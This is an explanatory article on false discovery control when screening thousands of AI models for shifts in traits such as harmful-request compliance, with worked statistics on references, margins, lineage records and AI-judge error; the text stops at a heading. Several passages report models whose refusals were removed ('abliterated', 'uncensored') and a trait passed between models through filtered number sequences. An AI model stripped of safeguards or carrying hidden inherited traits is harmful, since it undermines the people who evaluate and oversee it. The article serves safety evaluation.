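# Multiple comparisons and false discovery control when screening thousands of AI models for trait shifts

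## Why screening many models produces many false alarms

Each statistical test has a small chance of producing a false positive, so a large enough batch of tests will produce some even if there is nothing to find. This is called the multiple comparisons problem. False discovery control methods limit false positives to a known share of the reported results. Geneticists adopted these methods when they began testing thousands of genes in a single experiment, and anyone who tests thousands of AI models faces the same problem.

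A *trait* is a measurable behavioural tendency of a model, such as how often it complies with harmful requests or flatters the user. The tests look for *trait shifts*, which are differences in a trait between a model and its *reference* that exceed a stated margin. The reference may be another model, usually the one the developer started from, or an earlier measurement of the same model.

### What there is to screen

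Most of the models that an outsider can test are on Hugging Face, a website where companies and hobbyists publish models for download. It had more than 3 million models in September 2026, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), the chip maker's announcement that it would buy the site. Most developers start from an existing model. They train it further (fine-tuning), average its weights with another's (merging), attach a small set of extra weights (an adapter), or store the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware (quantization). A base model and everything derived from it in these ways make up a *model family*. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) describes most public models as descendants of a few foundation models, but this is background to its argument about inheritance, not the result of a count.

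The most detailed map of the families is in a slightly older paper, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which collected the records of 1.86 million models and linked derivatives to their parents wherever the site had logged the connection. One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and holds 147 models over five generations. The base model has eighteen children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantizations, and all the later descendants come through two of the fine-tunes. Some lineages run to nearly 40 generations, but many trees are wide and shallow, with many models made directly from one parent. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 fine-tuning links and about 120 million pairs of siblings, so the average fine-tuned model has more than 1,200 siblings, though a few enormous families pull that average up.

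The map contains fewer than 200,000 fine-tuning links among 1.86 million models, too few to show by themselves that most models descend from a few bases. Related models may have no logged link, and two sizes of the same release count as separate families.

The study also found that models in the same family shared more traits than models paired at random, and that siblings resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. These traits were metadata, the entries in a model's public description such as its licence, language and task. If models in the same family also had similar refusal rates, a screener could use evidence about one derivative to help assess its siblings. Laufer and colleagues' result makes this similarity plausible, but they did not test it because they measured no behaviour.

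Some single model families are now too large for anyone to inspect by hand. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's open model series. By the end of November the figure had passed 170,000, according to *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Hugging Face's whole collection grew from 2.43 to 2.96 million models in the first seven months of 2026, a net gain of about 2,500 a day, based on figures in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on Hugging Face's summer report.

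Testing a few thousand well-chosen models, rather than all of them, would cover a good part of actual use. According to the same article, 85.6% of the models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) took the 200 most downloaded models of each week over five years. These 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

A company that serves a commercial model over the internet can replace the model's weights, hidden instructions or safety filters without changing the product name. Outsiders see no new upload, so they have to keep measuring the service and comparing the results with their own earlier measurements.

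### Chance, cutoffs and two kinds of error rate

Suppose a base model complies with 54 of 538 harmful requests (10.0%), and a fine-tuned version complies with 72 of 538 (13.4%). The fine-tuning may have weakened the model's refusals, or both models may have the same underlying compliance rate and differ here by chance, as a fair coin can give 60 heads in 100 throws.

The second possibility is the *null hypothesis*, that a given model has not shifted on a given trait. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one seen if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is about 0.044, so two models with identical compliance rates would show a gap at least this large, in this direction, about 4 times in 100.

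The probability that the model has not shifted depends on how common real shifts are, which the p-value of 0.044 does not take into account. Most of the trouble with large screens comes from mistaking the p-value for this probability.

To get a yes-or-no answer, a screener sets a cutoff, conventionally 5%, and reports every hypothesis whose p-value falls below it. Each such report is a *flag*, and a flag on an unshifted model is a false flag. With a 5% cutoff, one in twenty tests of unshifted models produces a false flag, on average. *Power* is the probability that a test flags a real shift of a given size. A larger sample raises power, and so does a looser cutoff, but a looser cutoff also produces more false flags.

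These definitions concern one test. For many tests the screener first fixes the *screening list*, meaning all the hypotheses (one model, one trait, one time) that share a single correction. Two error rates then apply to the list as a whole:

- The *family-wise error rate* (FWER) is the probability of at least one false flag anywhere in the screening list. The "family" in this name is the statisticians' word for a set of hypotheses and has nothing to do with model families.
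- The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of flags that are false, counted as zero when there are no flags.

"Expected" means an average over hypothetical repetitions of the whole screen, so the share in any one screen can be higher or lower. If no model has shifted, every flag is false and the FWER and FDR are equal. Otherwise, the FWER is the stricter standard. It suits a screener who plans to accuse developers publicly based on the list alone. Someone who plans to retest each flagged model can tolerate a few false flags and will usually care more about the FDR.

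### 5,000 models and 20 traits

Suppose a screener tests 5,000 models for shifts in 20 traits. That makes 100,000 null hypotheses, one for each pair of model and trait. Suppose also that 1,000 of them are false because the trait really has shifted, and that each real shift raised the rate of the behaviour from 10% to 15%. The 1% share of real shifts is an illustrative assumption.

The screener puts 538 prompts to the model and 538 to its reference, and tests only for an increase (a one-sided test). When the true rates are 10% and 15%, the standard error of the observed difference, its typical chance variation, is

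√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 538] ≈ 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points.

A one-sided 5% cutoff flags any difference larger than 1.645 standard errors. The real difference of 5 points is about 2.49 standard errors, so the observed difference, which varies by chance, exceeds the cutoff in 80% of cases. Many researchers consider this 80% power respectable for a single experiment.

Across the whole list it goes badly:

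- 99,000 unshifted hypotheses × 5% = 4,950 false flags
- 1,000 real shifts × 80% = 800 true flags

Of 5,750 flags, 86% are false. The 5% cutoff sets the share of unshifted hypotheses that are flagged, not the share of flags that are false. Most flags are false because there are 99 unshifted hypotheses for every real shift.

False alarms are also common when counted by model. With 20 traits and a 5% cutoff, an unshifted model gets one false flag on average. If the traits vary independently, its chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so a rule that reports every model with any flag would report almost two-thirds of the unshifted models.

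In practice, the comparisons are probably not independent. This doesn't change the average of 4,950 false flags, but it does change the spread around that average. If a screener compares hundreds of sibling models with a single set of 538 answers from their common base, any sampling error in that set affects every comparison. If the base's answers come out one standard error too low, the false-flag rate among its unshifted derivatives roughly doubles, to about 10%, and if they come out one standard error too high, false flags in that family nearly vanish.

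Collecting more data does not solve the problem by itself. With unlimited prompts, the test would catch all 1,000 real shifts but still raise 4,950 false flags, 83% of all flags. Using 538 prompts for each of 100,000 pairings already requires 53.8 million answers, before counting the references.

A stricter cutoff reduces false flags but misses more real shifts. At 0.1% instead of 5%, the screener expects 99 false flags, but the power falls from 80% to about 27%, so about 730 of the 1,000 real shifts go undetected. Procedures that control the FDR use the data to choose a cutoff that keeps the FDR at a level set in advance, but they still miss some real shifts in exchange for fewer false flags.

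### Rarer shifts, repeated sweeps

The 86% depends heavily on how common real shifts are. Holding the cutoff, the power and the 100,000 hypotheses fixed gives the following:

| Real shifts | False flags | True flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 4,500 | 8,000 | 36% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 4,950 | 800 | 86% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 4,995 | 80 | 98% |
| 10 (0.01%) | about 5,000 | 8 | 99.8% |

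The number of false flags barely changes from row to row, while the number of true flags falls. This is a problem for safety work because the most alarming shifts may well be among the rarest. If a screener looks for one of these shifts at a conventional cutoff, nearly all of the flags will be false, even if the test is sound.

Repeating the sweep produces more false flags. Suppose the screener reruns it every week with fresh answers from both sides, and nothing further changes in any model. Each week brings another 4,950 false flags on average, or about 257,000 in a year. Over that year, each unshifted hypothesis has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of being flagged at least once. Sweeps after the first few weeks find few new real shifts, since three sweeps already catch 99% of them. A list of every hypothesis flagged during the year would contain about 92,000 false entries and 1,000 true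 ones.

In the example, the number of tests grows with the number of models, traits and points in time. It helps to consider these separately, because correcting for one does not correct for the others.

Models are the most numerous part of the screen, they are related to one another, and new ones keep arriving. With 2,500 new models a day and 20 traits tested on each, the 5% cutoff would yield about 2,500 false flags a day if none of the new models had shifted. Someone who must judge each upload before seeing the next needs an online testing method, which does not require knowing the total number of tests in advance.

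Screeners test only a few traits and choose which ones, so the danger is selective reporting. A p-value of 0.03 is much weaker evidence of a shift when it is the smallest of 20 than when the screener tested a single trait. If none of the 20 traits had shifted and the tests were independent, the smallest p-value would still be 0.03 or lower 46% of the time. An analyst who writes up only the striking trait hides the other 19 comparisons, perhaps without meaning to.

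Monitoring can continue indefinitely, and a monitor with any fixed cutoff will eventually raise a false alarm. The useful quantity is therefore how long it runs before its first false alarm, which is a subject of change detection theory.

### Models that announce the change

Some shifts can be identified from a model's tags, without statistics. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the site held more than 6,500 models tagged as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". All three labels mean that someone has removed the model's safeguards, in the case of abliteration by editing out the part of the network that governs refusal. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 such repositories by September 2025, using a broader list of keywords that included "roleplay" and "unlock". Because the searches differed, the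 two counts do not show a decline, and the larger one probably includes some models with their safeguards intact.

The labels seem mostly accurate, judging by a small sample. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of the modified models and to five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. If a single pair of models had those rates, the gap between them on 50 prompts each would be more than seven standard errors. In the running example, it took 538 prompts to detect a gap of two and a half standard errors.

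Such models are best left off the screening list for the trait they advertise. Including 1,000 of them in the example would add 1,000 near-certain true flags and lower the false share of flags from 86% to 73%, but the screener would find no more hidden shifts and raise just as many false flags.

A developer may weaken a model's refusals as a side effect of training it for something else and may never know, in which case the model's description won't mention the change. Many models also have little or no documentation. A third of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no descriptive page, and when both a parent model and its child had one, the child's was about half as long.

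## Deciding what counts as a shift and which comparisons to make

To test whether a model has shifted on a trait, the screener must choose what to compare it with, how large a difference matters, and which hypotheses will share a correction. The screener must make these choices before seeing the data, because someone who already knows the results can usually find a version of the question that gives the answer they want.

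### The reference

A derivative model has four natural points of comparison: its immediate parent, the root of its family (the model from which all the others descend), its own earlier version, and the average of its family. Different comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

Earlier research had found that a trait can pass from one model to another through unrelated data in a single step. To find out how long such a trait lasts, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a harmless one, a fondness for owls, through ten generations of models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of Alibaba's smaller models, to name the owl when asked about animals, then had it write thousands of number sequences. They discarded every output that contained words and trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the rest. Each copy then wrote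 the numbers used to train the next.

There were three such chains, and every model answered 20 questions about animals, three times each. The owl-trained models mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original Qwen never mentioned an owl in 300 answers.

Suppose a screener now tests generation ten for an increase in owl mentions:

| Reference | Owl rate in the reference | Finding for generation ten (21%) |
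|---|---|---|
| Generation nine | about 23% | no increase |
| Root (the original Qwen) | 0 of 300 answers | large increase |
| Average of the ten generations | about 33% | no increase |
| Generation ten, measured earlier | about 21% | no increase |

(The 23% and 33% are estimates, based on the average decay per generation.)

Only a comparison with the root model detects the inherited trait. Comparing each model with its parent shows a single jump, from 0% to 100% at the owl training, followed by a decline. The parent is therefore the right reference for locating where a trait entered a lineage, but a poor one for finding which models have it. Testing for changes in either direction would hardly help, because detecting the last drop, from 23% to 21%, with 80% power takes more than 8,000 answers from each model.

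Vo and colleagues picked two of the three chains because most of the outputs from the first model in each chain passed the filter. They also studied only one strong trait in one base model. Other traits may fade faster or slower, but the choice of reference would matter in the same way.

Comparing a model with its root can also miss a shift. If one developer strengthens a model's refusals and another undoes the work, the final model looks unchanged relative to the root, and only a comparison with the parent shows the loss. For a commercial service, the only reference available is often an earlier version of the same model, but this comparison can't show anything that was already there at the first measurement. The earlier version used as the reference should also stay fixed, because a screener who replaces it after every sweep will miss slow drift. The family average is precise because it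 draws on many models. Comparing a model with it cancels out whatever fine-tuning does to all of them, so it also hides a shift that most of the family shares.

The root model is the best main reference when screening for unwanted traits. The screener can then compare only the flagged models with their parents to find out where the trait came from. Making both comparisons for every model would double the number of hypotheses to 200,000.

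"Root" needs a precise definition because developers often release both a pretrained version of a model and an instruct version, which is trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) scored both versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and seven derivatives. The pretrained version scored 17.5 points lower on safety than the instruct version. One derivative, Aegis-SFT-DPO, scored 14.2 points below the instruct version but 3.3 points above the pretrained version, so whether its safety appears to have fallen or risen depends on which version is treated as the root.

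The weights suggest the second comparison is the fair one. In the layer Han and Takahashi examined, Aegis-SFT-DPO and the pretrained version both differ from the instruct version by 18.3%, while five of the other derivatives differ from it by less than 4%. The maker of Aegis-SFT-DPO probably started from the pretrained model and made it slightly safer.

### The margin

The usual null hypothesis, that two rates are exactly equal, is almost certainly false for a fine-tuned model, because changing the weights changes at least a few answers. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on its own answers, which should have taught it nothing new, but its harmfulness score still changed slightly.

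With enough prompts, a screener will flag even a trivial increase. If fine-tuning raised a compliance rate from 10.0% to 10.5%, a test with 538 prompts would flag it about 8% of the time, and a test with 100,000 prompts would flag it 98% of the time. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own workings, avoided the ordinary test because, with more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect too small to matter would have been statistically significant. A null hypothesis of exact equality makes sense mainly when a provider says that the model behind a service has not changed at all.

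The remedy is a *margin*, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. The null hypothesis is then that the model's rate exceeds its reference's by no more than the margin δ. The test statistic is

z = (observed difference − δ) / standard error,

and a one-sided 5% test flags the model when z exceeds 1.645. Statisticians call this a minimum-effect test. Take the earlier pair of models that complied with 54 and 72 of 538 harmful requests. The difference is 3.35 points and its standard error 1.96. Without a margin, z is 1.71 and the p-value 0.044. With a margin of 3 points, z drops to 0.18 and the p-value rises to 0.43, so the data give almost no reason to think that the increase exceeds 3 points.

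Requiring shifts to exceed a margin makes real ones harder to detect. An increase from 10% to 15% exceeds a 3-point margin by only 2 points, so a test with 538 prompts per model detects it 26% of the time, compared with 80% without the margin. Detecting it 80% of the time with the margin takes about 3,360 prompts per model, more than six times as many.

In return, the margin lets extra data reduce false flags. With 3,360 prompts, the 99,000 unshifted hypotheses in the running example still produce 4,950 false flags without a margin, but practically none with the 3-point margin. This is a best case, since the example assumes that unshifted models match their references exactly. A derivative whose true difference is exactly 3 points would have a 5% chance of a false flag.

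Some analysts, including geneticists, run the ordinary test first and then discard any flag with a small observed difference. *From reads to genes to pathways*, a guide to software for comparing gene activity, describes an ordinary test that flagged more than 5,000 genes. It advises against trimming such a list by effect size, because doing so fails to control the FDR. Observed differences contain noise, so a model can pass the filter even when its true shift is within the margin. For example, a model's true increase might be 2.9 points, just inside a 3-point margin. With 538 prompts, the ordinary test followed by a 3-point filter flags this model 44% of the time, while the minimum-effect test flags it less than 5% of the time.

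The direction of the test also needs declaring. Vikhr-Instruct, another of the derivatives that Han and Takahashi scored, came out 6.2 points safer than the instruct version, and a one-sided test for harm would pass over it. Where both directions matter, geneticists use a two-sided test called TREAT. For an observed difference x, a standard error s and a margin e, *Topconfects* gives its p-value as

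p = [1 − F((|x| − e)/s)] + [1 − F((|x| + e)/s)],

where F is the cumulative *t* distribution, close to the normal curve in large samples. If e is zero, this is the ordinary two-sided test.

Rare behaviours need a margin expressed as a ratio, as in genetics, where the guide uses a 1.5-fold change. If a model's rate of some dangerous act rises from 0.1% to 1%, the increase is tenfold but less than one percentage point.

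### How large a margin

Fraser and colleagues provide the best available evidence on how large a margin safety scores need. They fine-tuned two small models, from Meta and Mistral, on general question-and-answer data with no safety-related questions. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training, and collected 150 checkpoints (saved snapshots of a model during training). They tested each checkpoint on 440 harmful prompts. In the most extreme case, changing only the seed changed the share of prompts a Llama model complied with from 73% to 82%.

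This 9-point gap is the largest of many, so it overstates the typical one, and chance in the answers may have added to it.

Whether the margin should be that wide depends on the question. The 82% model does comply more often than its twin, and someone deciding whether to use it has no reason to care that the seed caused the difference. To attribute the difference to the training data, the margin should be about 9 points, since a smaller difference could come from the seed. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) used a margin of 2 points of accuracy and checked afterwards that this was close to the average spread between the best and worst of three seeds.

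In the running example, a 9-point margin would exclude all 1,000 real shifts. That margin came from models that complied with most harmful requests, and a rate near 10% has less room to vary. For a trait that starts near 10%, a screener interested in the models themselves could reasonably use a margin of 3 to 5 points. This range is a judgement, and a small seed experiment on the trait would give it better support.

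Repeated runs of the same model also give different scores, and Fraser and colleagues saw more of this variation in fine-tuned models than in base models. This variation belongs in the standard error, which shrinks with more answers. Widening the margin to cover it too would count the same noise twice.

Part of the variation comes from *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. In the same experiments, a higher temperature raised average compliance in the Llama models and had no visible effect in the Mistral ones. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four other models and found the lowest compliance at the highest temperature, perhaps because the answers became less coherent. Because these results are so mixed, nobody can correct for a difference in temperature afterward, so the model and its reference need the same setting.

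Larsen also ran 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of seed and temperature. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts changed label (refusal, partial answer or compliance) at least once. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% changed across seeds, partly because the AI judge that assigned the labels was inconsistent. Many of these changes cancel out in an overall rate, but a screener who may choose among several runs can still pick one that gives the result they want. The plan should therefore specify the number of answers per prompt.

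The prompts and the judge should also be fixed. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that changing either one can change the conclusions about the effect of fine-tuning. Some of their models, trained on multiple-choice questions, answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe.

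Removing the system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation, can hide a trait completely. When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's default system prompt, their tenth-generation models mentioned owls in none of 180 answers. The owl-trained models that started the chains still mentioned owls 75% to 87% of the time.

A margin chosen after the results are known proves little, because any difference will fit within a wide enough margin. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, a reviewer suggested a 7-point margin after the main outcomes were known. All five comparisons fell within it, and the researchers rightly labelled the finding exploratory.

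Readers may disagree with the declared margin, so the screener can report the largest margin at which each pair would still be flagged. For the pair with 54 and 72 compliances, this is 3.35 − 1.645 × 1.96, or about 0.1 points, so the pair is flagged only if almost any increase counts as important.

A screener can conclude that an increase is smaller than the margin only if the upper confidence limit falls below the margin, so the lack of a flag is not enough. With 538 prompts, a 3-point margin and a base rate of 10%, only about half of the unshifted models would meet this standard, and the rest would remain undecided. A difference can also be statistically significant and still be smaller than the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found significant differences of at most 4.8 points between the two languages in four models, and all four met its test of equivalence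 within 10 points.

### The screening list

The same p-value can pass or fail depending on which other hypotheses are on the list. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to control the FWER, divides the 5% cutoff by the number of hypotheses. Suppose one model has a p-value of 0.001 for flattery. On a list of that model's 20 traits, the cutoff is 0.0025, so the result is flagged. On a list of all 5,000 models tested for flattery, the cutoff is 0.00001, so the same p-value is 100 times too large to be flagged.

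Both lists are defensible, so the choice between them has to be made before the results are in. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) gives the freedom to choose how tests are grouped as one reason why corrections work poorly in laboratory research. A biologist could group the same tests by type of behaviour, by research question or even by the figure in which they appear. Someone screening models could group them by model, trait, family or week, and after the sweep would know which grouping keeps the most interesting flag significant. Grouping tests, for example by model family, can also make a screen more sensitive, provided that the plan specifies the grouping.

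Correcting each trait separately can draw the screener's attention to traits where every flag is false. This approach seems natural because different people may care about different traits, but the screener will tend to look at the traits with flags. Suppose the screener holds the FDR at 5% within each of the 20 traits, and nothing has shifted on 19 of them. Each of those 19 has a 5% chance of producing at least one flag, and any such flag is false. If the results are independent across traits, the chance of a flag on at least one of the 19 is 62% (1 − 0.95¹⁹).

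Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011), in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, proved that ordinary corrections within each list cannot prevent this. They also showed that the average false share per list can be far below the false share of all flags combined. If 36 lists have one true flag each and four lists have ten flags each, half of them false, the average false share across these 40 lists is 5%, yet 20 of the 76 flags (26%) are false. *Many Phenotypes without Many False Discoveries* (2015) similarly concluded that, in genetic studies of many traits, controlling the FDR separately for each trait does not control the overall rate.

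Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous inference*, argued that pooling everything can be just as harmful. His example compares brain scans of six dyslexic and six other children at 15,443 locations, with the FDR set at 10%. A pooled analysis flagged 198 locations, nine of them in the back half of the brain. Separate analyses flagged 281 in the front half and none in the back. Pooling had hidden probable differences in the front, where they were common, and produced doubtful ones in the back, where they were rare. Efron also pointed out that splitting a list in two and testing each part separately doubles the error under Bonferroni, whereas the FDR, being a rate, usually stays controlled.

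This defence works only if each list has a reasonable number of expected flags. If the 1,000 real shifts were spread evenly, with 50 on each trait, separate lists would probably do little harm to the overall rate. They are riskier when some traits have almost no real shifts, and those may include the traits that matter most for safety. One pooled list of all 100,000 comparisons is therefore the safer default. However, a pooled correction does not limit the share of false flags for any one trait, so a screener who expects to act on a single trait, such as help with weapons, should plan a separate list for it.

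Correcting each weekly sweep separately controls the false discovery rate within that sweep, but false flags gradually build up in the combined list. Suppose every sweep yields 200 flags, of which 190 are true and 10 are false, matching the 5% target. If no model changes, the same 190 real shifts come back each week, while the false flags mostly fall on new hypotheses. After a year, the combined list has 190 true entries and about 520 false ones, so 73% of it is wrong. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) describes the general pattern, in which false findings keep accumulating and eventually outnumber a limited set of true ones.

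### Missing and false lineage records

All of this assumes that the screener knows which model came from which. Hugging Face has a field for naming a model's base, but filling it in is optional and nobody verifies the entry. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found it filled in for 29.6% of 1.92 million models, though some of the rest are original models with no parent to name. Many models also have no descriptive page. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) puts the share at over 60%, about twice what Laufer and colleagues found. In the survey behind *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), only 27.9% of people who publish models and 31.4% of those who build software with them had managed to trace the lineage of a model they wanted to use.

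Even when the field is filled in, the records often lack details about training and safety. In January 2026, Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 derivatives that named one of four popular small base models, from Meta, DeepSeek, Google and Alibaba, or a close variant. A keyword search narrowed these to 1,298 with some description of their training or safety. An AI judge then found that 1,067 of the descriptions included the task, 1,060 the method, 362 the training data and 147 anything about safety. Only 65 included all four.

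The size of a family depends on how the screener defines it. Hugging Face listed 244 fine-tunes and adapters under Alibaba's pretrained Qwen3-1.7B. Han and Takahashi also searched under near-duplicate names, such as the instruct version, and collected 562. They found some tags that did not match.

The scarcity of information about training data makes inheritance harder to trace. Every generation in the owl experiment was a fresh copy of the same Qwen model, so an accurate base-model entry would list that original model each time. The trait passed from one generation to the next only through the training data.

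Other records are deliberately wrong. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) distinguishes developers who hide that they built on someone else's model from those who falsely claim that someone else's model was built on theirs. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) recount in *modelDNA* that the makers of Llama3-V turned out in 2024 to have copied much of it from another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

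Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that identifies a model's ancestor from a small sample of its weights. It picked the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. At about two minutes per model, a single computer could check 5,000 models in a week. But the test was small, and the tool compares models against only 37 known bases. It also has trouble telling closely related models apart, and it cannot detect that a model learned from another's outputs, which is how the owl trait spread.

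Dropping models of unknown parentage would be a mistake, because a developer with something to hide has a reason to leave the field blank. It would be better to set a rule in advance. The screener could compare each model with the base identified from its weights when the match is strong, and otherwise with a fixed threshold, such as 15% compliance. Statistical correction does not fix a wrong reference. If the screener had compared Aegis-SFT-DPO with the instruct version, more prompts and a stricter cutoff would only have made the misleading 14-point loss look more certain.

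## Turning trait measurements into valid evidence

Methods for controlling false flags take p-values or e-values as input and assume they are valid. A p-value is valid if, whenever the null hypothesis is true, it falls at or below any threshold t with probability at most t. A correction cannot fix p-values that break this rule, and an error too small to matter in one test can make the results of 100,000 tests unreliable.

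Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give an example from genetics that also applies to screening models. Suppose a program understates every p-value by 0.00001. In a single test with a 5% cutoff, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 5.001%. Across 100,000 hypotheses, the Bonferroni cutoff is 0.0000005, so any hypothesis with a true p-value below 0.0000105 passes. If no model has shifted, the chance of at least one false flag rises from 5% to 65%.

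### One model and one trait

The earlier pair of models complied with 54 and 72 of 538 harmful requests. The standard error of 1.96 points treated the two sets of answers as unrelated, but both models answered the same prompts, and a request that gets past one of them will often get past the other. Suppose the answers line up like this:

| | Derivative complied | Derivative refused |
|---|---|---|
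| Base complied | 45 | 9 |
| Base refused | 27 | 457 |

For each prompt, the screener takes the difference between the two answers, which is 1 if only the derivative complied, −1 if only the base complied and 0 otherwise. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the paired standard error as the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With 538 prompts, it is 1.11 points here. The 3.35-point gap is then 3.03 standard errors, and the p-value drops from 0.044 to 0.0012 on the same data. The gain depends on how closely the two models' answers match, and it disappears if they are unrelated. Ignoring the pairing usually loses power but doesn't raise extra false flags.

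Ignoring similarity among the prompts makes the p-values too small. Ten wordings of a request for a phishing email contain much less information than ten different requests. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) checked 15 sets of test prompts for clustering, using a statistic that is near 0.5 for randomly scattered prompts and near 1 for tight clusters. All 15 scored above 0.6, including three sets from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. On four sets of attacks against two small models, treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

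If the factor is two, 538 prompts carry as much information as 269, and the true standard error is 1.41 times the reported one. A test with a 5% cutoff then has a real false-positive rate of 12%, which a careful reader might accept for a single result. With the 0.1% cutoff, the running example would produce about 1,430 false flags among its 99,000 unshifted hypotheses, instead of the expected 99.

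The remedy is a clustered standard error. For n prompts with differences d and average difference d̄, its square is

SE² = (1/n²) × Σ over clusters of [Σ within the cluster of (d − d̄)]².

If scores within a cluster of prompts tend to deviate from the mean in the same direction, their deviations add up before squaring and the standard error grows. If every prompt is its own cluster, the formula reduces to the ordinary standard error formula. The clustered formula needs a few dozen clusters to work well, and the screener has to define them before seeing the answers.

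Repeated answers to one prompt also form a cluster. Suppose the screener asks each prompt ten times and the answers to a given prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The ten repeats shrink the standard error of a model's rate by about 26%. Treating all 5,380 answers as independent would shrink it by 68% and overstate the evidence. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, reports that clustered standard errors can be three times the usual ones or more. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If so, tests with a nominal 5% cutoff raise false flags 16 to 26% of the time. That paper resamples whole questions, together with all their paraphrases, to estimate the error.

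New random seeds don't guarantee independent repeats. In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that separate runs may share a cache or some state on the provider's servers. They also limit their conclusions to the exact questions on a benchmark, so they count only the randomness of the answers as error, not the choice of questions. A screener who wants to estimate how often a model complies with harmful requests in general has to count both.

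### Errors of an AI judge

In a screen of this size, another AI model usually has to judge whether each answer complied with the request. If the judge errs equally often on a derivative and its base, the errors mostly cancel out. But if it errs more often on one of them, for example because fine-tuning changed the derivative's style, it can create an apparent shift. Suppose both models truly comply with 10% of requests, but the judge mistakes 1% of the base's refusals for compliance and 4% of the derivative's. The judged rates are then 10.9% and 13.6%. With 538 prompts, a one-sided 5% test flags this unshifted derivative about 38% of the time, and with ten times as many prompts it almost always does.

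Researchers often defend a judge by showing that it agrees well with human raters. Arawjo (2026) simulated this practice in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and found that high agreement does not ensure a low false positive rate. For ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which is conventionally called almost perfect, and fell to the intended 5% only above 0.99. This is probably because a judge's small systematic bias is easier to detect when its random error is low. For yes-or-no labels, such as those used for compliance, better agreement did reduce the risk, but one simulated judge still produced false positives about 37% of the time at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement).

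Arawjo also found the problem in real data. Six AI judges graded 860 student essays on four topics, and their averaged scores agreed with human raters' scores at a kappa of 0.66 on a random sample. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but trained raters' scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47).

The package corrects for this with *prediction-powered inference*, which combines many judge scores with a few human labels. In its simplest form,

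corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + average of (human label − judge's label) on the labelled answers.

If the judge reports 13.4% compliance overall, but on 100 randomly chosen answers it counts 14 compliances where people count 11, subtracting the 3-point difference gives a corrected rate of 10.4%. The standard error has to include the uncertainty of this correction. The labelled answers must be a random sample that nobody used to tune the judge. On the essays, the corrected p-value was 0.31. When Arawjo redrew the labelled sample 300 times, the corrected test gave a significant result in 5% of the draws.

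The human labels largely determine how much such a correction can show. With N judged answers, N₀ of them labelled by people, and a correlation ρ between judge and people, the combined data are worth about

N₀ / [1 − ρ²(1 − N₀/N)]

human labels. With 538 answers, 30 labels and ρ² = 0.4, this comes to 48, far too few to detect a rise from 10% to 15%. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition. For every model and trait in the running example, that would take 3 million human labels.

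Prediction-powered inference is therefore better suited to retesting a short list of flags than to the first sweep. Sharing one set of labels across all models would require fewer labels, but it assumes that the judge errs equally on every model, which is in doubt. In the first sweep, the screener can at least use a margin wider than the judge's known biases and measure how much judge error widens the spread of results.

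### Permutation p-values

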